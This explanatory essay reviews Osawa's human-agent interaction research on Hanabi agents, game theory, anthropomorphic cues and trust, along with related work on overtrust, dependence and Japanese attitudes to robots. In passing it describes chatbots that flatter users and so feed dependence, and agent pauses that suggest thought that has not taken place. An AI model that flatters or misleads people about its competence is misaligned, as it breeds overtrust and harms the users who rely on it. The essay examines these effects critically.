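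This is theory of mind in a limited sense, because the program assumes that its partner follows the same rules it does. In *Emergence of Cooperative Impression With Self-Estimation, Thinking Time, and Concordance of Risk*, Osawa, Kawagoe and colleagues (2021) report that when two copies of the program played together, an average of 84 percent of their guesses about their own cards were right. With human partners, who did not always follow those rules, the figure fell to 63 percent. For instance, people sometimes gave a hint to protect a card that the team could not replace, and the program took it as an instruction to play the card.

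A high score in Hanabi does not require this kind of inference. Osawa and colleagues cite programs that averaged 24.7 points in five-player games using a strategy based on a mathematical puzzle about guessing the colour of one's own hat. All the players follow the same code, so they do not have to interpret one another. Playing with a stranger is a better test of reading intentions.

### What people thought of the Hanabi agent

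Osawa and colleagues ran three experiments on how people judged such agents. In the first, 12 male students who had never played Hanabi each played two games with the program that guessed its own cards, two with a version that acted only on information it was certain of, and two with another person. They rated their partner on seven-point scales after each game.

The benefits were clearest when the researchers looked only at the 17 games, out of 23 with usable data, in which at least half of the cards the program played on a guess succeeded. Players there rated the guessing program about one point higher than the other version for friendliness, wisdom, consideration of their actions and acting as they intended. Its ratings did not differ significantly from those of human partners. It also averaged more points, 19.8 against 17.7, but this difference was not significant.

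Choosing the successful games makes the program look better than it would to an ordinary user. Its guesses had worked in those games, and people may like any partner whose moves work. The result supports the narrower conclusion that people think better of an agent when it reads their intentions correctly. It doesn't show that guessing improves people's opinion of an agent overall, because an agent that guesses will sometimes be wrong.

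In the second experiment, the program normally waited 3.5 seconds before acting, but one version waited 7.5 seconds before a random hint and 9.5 seconds before a random discard. Twenty students played with this version and with one that always took the same time. They thought the version with varied pauses seemed more worried, but overall they did not find it significantly cleverer or friendlier. Only eight students noticed the difference in timing, and they rated the varied version as cleverer and friendlier.

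Fifteen of the students then compared these pauses with random ones. The researchers told them beforehand that both versions used the same algorithm and differed only in timing. The students still rated the version with meaningful pauses as cleverer (5.47 vs. 4.50) and found its intentions easier to understand (5.43 vs. 4.30). Average game scores were almost identical.

So a pause can make a program seem more intelligent without making it play any better, even when people know that the algorithm is the same. A long pause did carry information, since it meant that the program had found nothing better than a random move. But it also suggested careful thought that had not taken place, much as the eyes of AgencyGlass can suggest attention. People could trust an agent too much if it seems more intelligent than it is.

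In the third experiment, 30 students played with a cautious agent and with one that took risks. The risk-taking agent would play a card with a 33 percent chance of success if the team had made no mistakes, but not after one mistake. Osawa and colleagues expected people to prefer an agent whose attitude to risk resembled their own, but results from a standard questionnaire on risk-taking did not support this. The two agents' average scores were 15.5 and 15.4.

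More optimistic students tended to find the risk-taking agent more predictable (r = 0.37, p = 0.04), and Osawa and colleagues treat this as support for their hypothesis. But it was one of 14 correlations they tested, and at least one such result would turn up by chance about half the time if the tests were independent. The experiment therefore gives little support to Osawa's argument in the 2025 interview that designers should fit AI to individual personalities, such as bold or cautious players.

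The participants in all three experiments were students, and the agents followed hand-written rules. The results are more useful as evidence of how people judge a partner than as a measure of what current AI can do, since a language model does not have to interpret a hint the way these agents did.

### Werewolf

Hanabi involves no ordinary conversation, which makes it easier for a program to handle. Osawa has also worked on Werewolf, a party game in which players talk to one another and try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. At Tsukuba, he and researchers from several fields formed a voluntary organisation to study the game. His publication list on researchmap, a Japanese directory of researchers, includes a 2015 work with Katagami and others on how a life-like agent should move while playing it.

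In Hanabi, the agent can assume that a hint is meant to help, because its partner shares its goal. In Werewolf, a helpful remark may come from a player who wants the listener to lose, so the agent has to work out whose side the speaker is on before it can interpret the remark.

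## What does this work imply for trust and overtrust in AI?

Osawa's experiments showed that designers can change how people respond to a machine without making it work any better. The experiments did not measure overtrust, which means relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants. Werewolf players know that anyone at the table may be lying, but people who ask a machine for help usually have no such warning and may overtrust it.

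### Osawa's writings on trust

In 2014 Osawa published the article "How should artificial intelligence be anthropomorphized?" in the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. His researchmap profile also lists a 2018 chapter on trust in artificial others in *信頼を考える* ("Thinking about trust"), a book that Minao Kukita describes in a review as a guide to how different fields, from philosophy to robotics, treat trust. The titles of the article and chapter show that Osawa addressed anthropomorphism and trust in AI, but not what he concluded.

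Osawa also co-wrote two articles in 2020, which appear in *Papers*, Keio University's list of his publications. One is about integrating gender into AI, and the other uses a virtual guide called "AI Sakura-san" as a case study. Yoji Kiyota, who co-wrote the second, summarises both in one line of his symposium slides, *趣旨説明と論点の整理* (2021), writing that field trials alone do not reveal every problem and that academic knowledge is needed too.

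AI Sakura-san is an on-screen character that helps station passengers with directions, train changes and sightseeing. In an interview with *アド・スタディーズ* ("Ad Studies", 2022), its maker explains that either a chatbot or a person working remotely can speak through the character. Other versions handle scheduling, job interviews and mental health.

This arrangement makes it hard to know how much to trust the character, because a passenger may not know whether a program or an employee is answering. People who have received good directions from Sakura-san may also trust the mental health version, although good directions are no evidence that this version is reliable. Researchers could easily miss this problem in a station trial.

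### Taking turns in a repeated game

Kukita regretted that no game theorist had contributed to the book, because game theory is central to much modern research on trust. Osawa had used it himself a few years earlier. As part of his PRESTO project, he studied how the timing of simple exchanges leads people to see intentions in a partner.

He used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose, for illustration, that a player who defects against a cooperator scores 7 points and the cooperator scores 0. If both cooperate, they score 3 each, and if both defect, they score 1 each. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Over many rounds, two players who always cooperate average 3 points a round. If they take turns defecting, each scores 7 in one round and 0 in the next, an average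 of 3.5.

Taking turns requires more trust than steady cooperation because one player always has to wait for a reward. Suppose that in the first round Aiko defects and earns 7 while Ken cooperates and earns 0. In the second round Ken defects, expecting Aiko to cooperate and accept 0. She could earn 1 by defecting again, which would leave him with 1 instead of 7. The players also have to settle who goes first.

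In his PRESTO report, Osawa calls this version the Anti-Max Prisoner's Dilemma and says that people who played it tried to read each other's intentions. He then ran computer simulations to compare it with the ordinary game, where steady cooperation scores best, and with a version where steady cooperation and turn-taking score equally (as they would if the 7 in the example were a 6). In the turn-taking game, the most successful simulated players evolved strategies with more branches, which let them respond differently to different partners, and they used these branches in their matches. Osawa takes this as a sign that the game requires players to infer their partner's intentions.

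The simulations don't establish that. Two players who copy each other's last move will take turns indefinitely if one defects and the other cooperates in the first round, without either needing any idea of what the other wants. Extra branches may help a player cope with many kinds of opponent without representing anyone's intentions. The games between people are more direct evidence, but the report gives no figures for them.

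Osawa also gave one of the evolved strategies to an anthropomorphized device. In a preliminary experiment, people found it easier to keep interacting with the device. That would help designers of appliances that people soon ignore, but it does not show that people trusted the device for good reason. People may keep using a machine because it is reliable or because its responses are interesting. Ken finds out in the next round of the game whether Aiko deserved his trust, but someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine may never find out that the answer was wrong.

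### From familiarity to overtrust

Osawa says in Keio University's 2026 interview that people understand a machine's words better when they feel familiar with it. This is useful when a printer gives instructions for clearing a paper jam. But if the instructions are wrong, someone who feels at ease with the printer might learn them just as well.

Familiarity could lead to overtrust, but this is an inference from Osawa's work, not one of his findings. It also assumes that familiarity makes people more willing to act on what they hear or less inclined to check it. His talking printer experiment measured how much visitors remembered, not whether they would have noticed an error.

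Research on voice assistants gives the assumption some support. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on the risks of human-like AI, cites a study in which people felt more emotional trust in an assistant with a realistic voice. It also cites evidence that people see fluent assistants as more intelligent and competent, and are therefore more likely to give them more tasks. A realistic voice can lead people to rely more on an assistant without making it more accurate. Whether this produces overtrust depends on how much the user trusted the assistant before, since someone who had been avoiding a reliable assistant would benefit from trusting it more.

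Human features might also reduce overtrust. People often expect an automated system to be perfect and then trust it too little once it makes a mistake. In *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners*, Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2022) tested whether a robot with a human-like body would make trust steadier. Participants in their online experiment did sums or identified emotions in photographs of faces after seeing a partner's answers. A picture and a short description introduced the partner as an AI, a robot or a human. Each type of partner got the first 12 problems right, the next 12 wrong and the last 12 right.

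The researchers recruited 258 people and analysed 26 in each of six groups. During the first 12 problems, participants trusted the AI more than the human, and their trust in the two changed differently when the errors began. Ratings for the robot were in between. Maehigashi and colleagues suggest that a human-like body might therefore help prevent both too much trust and too little.

This is weak evidence for putting a face on an AI. The reported significant differences are between the AI and the human, and the robot was not clearly different from either. The human had also supposedly answered the problems beforehand, while the AI and the robot appeared to work in real time. The experiment does show that trust need not rise with human-likeness, since the partner that looked least human started with an advantage.

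Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) provide much more evidence in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*. They reviewed 162 studies that compared people's responses to artificial and human partners who performed equally well, and combined the results of 146 of them. On average, people trusted artificial and human partners about equally. The evidence for this was strong in studies that measured behaviour, such as taking a risk on the partner, but ambiguous in studies that asked people how much they trusted their partner.

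People were, however, less generous towards artificial partners than towards human ones, and felt less moral concern for them. They also attributed less intention to them and held them less responsible for outcomes. These findings only partly fit the media equation, since people may rely on a machine as they would on a person but treat it differently in other ways.

Equal trust was reasonable in these studies because the partners performed equally well. It becomes overtrust when the machine performs worse than a person, and we can't tell from these results how quickly people notice that. The finding about responsibility is also a concern, because if people rely on a machine's advice but don't hold the machine responsible, someone else has to answer for mistakes, and users may not know who.

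### Choosing cues for a chatbot

Osawa's principle of adding only the cues a device needs could limit overtrust. If designers followed it strictly, a machine's appearance would be a fair guide to what it can do. In his PRESTO report, Osawa says the cues should suit the device's functions and its users' expectations. A printer might need eyes to direct attention to its toner cartridge, but not a face that looks concerned when the user is upset.

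Akbulut and colleagues cite research suggesting that human-like robots in healthcare can make people feel ashamed and so reluctant to share important information. A machine with fewer human-like cues might therefore be better at collecting that information.

The principle is harder to apply to chatbots. As Akbulut and colleagues explain, developers rarely program a chatbot's human-like cues one at a time. The underlying model acquires many of them from training text in which people describe their own feelings and experiences. Fluent language is also a cue, and designers can't remove it from a chatbot the way Osawa could leave the arms off a refrigerator.

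Developers still decide whether a chatbot has a name, a face or a human voice, and whether a typing icon appears before each reply. They can also change its behaviour across all conversations, for example by training it not to claim that it had a childhood. So Osawa's principle can still guide the design of a chatbot, but much of the work would be removing cues.

It is less clear what the remaining cues should fit. A printer has few functions, while a general chatbot may check a spreadsheet and later comfort someone. A warm manner that suits comforting someone could make the spreadsheet check seem more dependable than it is. Users' expectations are not a reliable guide either, because the cues help to create them. According to Akbulut and colleagues, people may expect a voice assistant to understand language even when it only retrieves prepared responses.

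The principle therefore works best for a chatbot with one narrow job, such as explaining a washing machine. A general chatbot might need to change its manner from task to task, using plainer language and stating its uncertainty clearly where mistakes would be serious. Researchers would have to test whether users noticed the change and checked the answers more carefully.

### Persuasion and dependence

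Limiting the cues of a single agent would not prevent several agents from influencing people together. *Effective Engagement by Agents for Sense of Ownership and Self-Determination* (2026), a paper from the 2025 conference that Osawa helped chair, reports an online survey of 400 people. Agents either addressed a participant directly or talked to each other while the participant overheard, with messages aimed at either individuals or groups. Messages aimed at individuals were more effective when participants overheard them.

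The study's purpose was to encourage people to take part in social causes, such as the UN's sustainable development goals, by strengthening their feeling that an issue was theirs and that they were deciding for themselves. A shop could stage the same kind of conversation to sell something. People who feel that a decision was their own may have little reason to ask who arranged the conversation they overheard. However, the study surveyed people's motivation and did not track what they did afterwards. Osawa's experiment with a face projected on the hand showed that a change in impressions does not always change behaviour.

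Dependence develops over time, whereas influence of this kind may last for one conversation. Tatsuya Nomura, a professor at Ryukoku University who also works on HAI, discussed dependence before a Japanese government panel on AI and consumer issues on 4 June 2026, in *対話型AIに対する依存* ("Dependence on conversational AI") (Nomura, 2026). He defines it as a habit that used to benefit someone but now harms them and is hard for them to control. By this definition, a person who spends hours with a chatbot is not dependent if doing so does not harm their life with others.

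Nomura distinguishes depending on AI as a tool from depending on it as a conveniently agreeable partner. For instance, someone might use a chatbot for counselling because it supports a view of themselves that they ought to revise. A human counsellor might challenge that view, but a chatbot that tends to flatter its users can help them keep it.

Dependence and overtrust can occur separately. A student may be unable to work without a chatbot that answers correctly, and a first-time user may believe a wrong answer. Flattery can contribute to both, because it makes conversations more pleasant and users less likely to discover their mistakes.

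In the 2026 interview, Osawa compares AI's answers to "the median of the data" and says that in principle they do not provide what would make a particular person happy. This is a reason not to let AI make personal decisions, but it describes chatbots only loosely, since they adapt their replies to what users tell them. Nomura worries about nearly the opposite, that the answers may suit the user too well. This is the greater danger for trust, because a bland answer at least gives people a reason to look elsewhere.

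The evidence on dependence is still limited. Nomura told the panel that research had increased since 2024 but remained scattered, and that existing questionnaires focused on how often people used AI as a tool and neglected their emotional ties to it. He listed the strength of anthropomorphism among the features researchers should investigate, so his presentation does not establish that human-like cues cause dependence. Researchers could use Osawa's method of separating cues to vary a chatbot's voice, name and tendency to agree independently, and see which of them made people keep using it to their own disadvantage.

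### Are Japanese attitudes to robots different?

Nomura wants a questionnaire designed for Japan, partly because of feelings such as *amae*, a wish to be indulged by someone close. Osawa has done most of his work in Japan, so his results may apply less well elsewhere if Japanese attitudes to machines are distinctive.

In *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and robots", 2022), the philosopher Makoto Kureha examines techno-animism, the common claim that Japanese people tend to see souls in objects and are therefore unusually friendly towards robots. He finds some support for the claim about souls. In two surveys, Japanese respondents were more likely than British and Irish people, or American students, to say that objects can have souls. But he finds no support for the claim that Japanese people are unusually friendly towards robots. In a seven-country comparison, for example, Americans had the most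 positive attitudes.

Koga, Persson and Laaksoharju (2022), in *AI人工物に対する意識と個人の心理的態度の関係*, also found little sign of Japanese uniqueness. They surveyed 1,818 people in Japan and 137 in Sweden about their attitudes to AI and about beliefs and experiences that might explain them. The ways these beliefs and experiences related to attitudes were more similar than different in the two countries. The researchers sought people interested in AI, often through existing contacts, so the survey cannot represent either population.

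Sakura (2022), in *AIと安心感* ("AI and a sense of security"), is more favourable to techno-animism and suggests that it could ease needless anxiety about AI. Kureha worries that praising it could hide the problems with treating machines as living things. These positions are compatible if the anxiety is needless, but some caution about AI is justified. Given the mixed evidence, companies should not assume that Japanese users are naturally comfortable with robots, much less that this comfort protects them from overtrust.

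### Dementia care and political debate

In his 2026 interview, Osawa describes a possible future in which AI looks after an older person with dementia when their behaviour is unsettled, and the person spends calmer periods with family and friends. Misplaced trust in such an AI could do serious harm. Osawa hopes AI can help people preserve their individuality and dignity. The interview also covers a conflict with the belief that society should accept people in their weakened states, and Osawa acknowledges that technology alone cannot solve such problems.

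A person with dementia may be unable to judge whether a machine deserves trust, so relatives and care workers would have to judge for them. A familiar voice might calm the person, but it might also persuade them to follow a mistaken instruction about medicine. It is also unclear who would decide that someone is too unsettled for human company, because relatives may want a rest even when the person wants them there. Osawa's library robot was meant to bring children together, whereas this system would take the family's place for part of the day, and it would do the person little good if the family then visited less.

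Osawa says everyone needs to discuss what kind of future is best, and engineers "should not avoid points of debate regarding politics and social design." Engineers can explain what a care system does when it fails and which of its cues might mislead people, but their expertise does not entitle them to decide how much human company a person with dementia should have. Those who sell such systems also have a financial interest in the answer. Osawa prefers to hold these discussions through science fiction (SF) prototyping.
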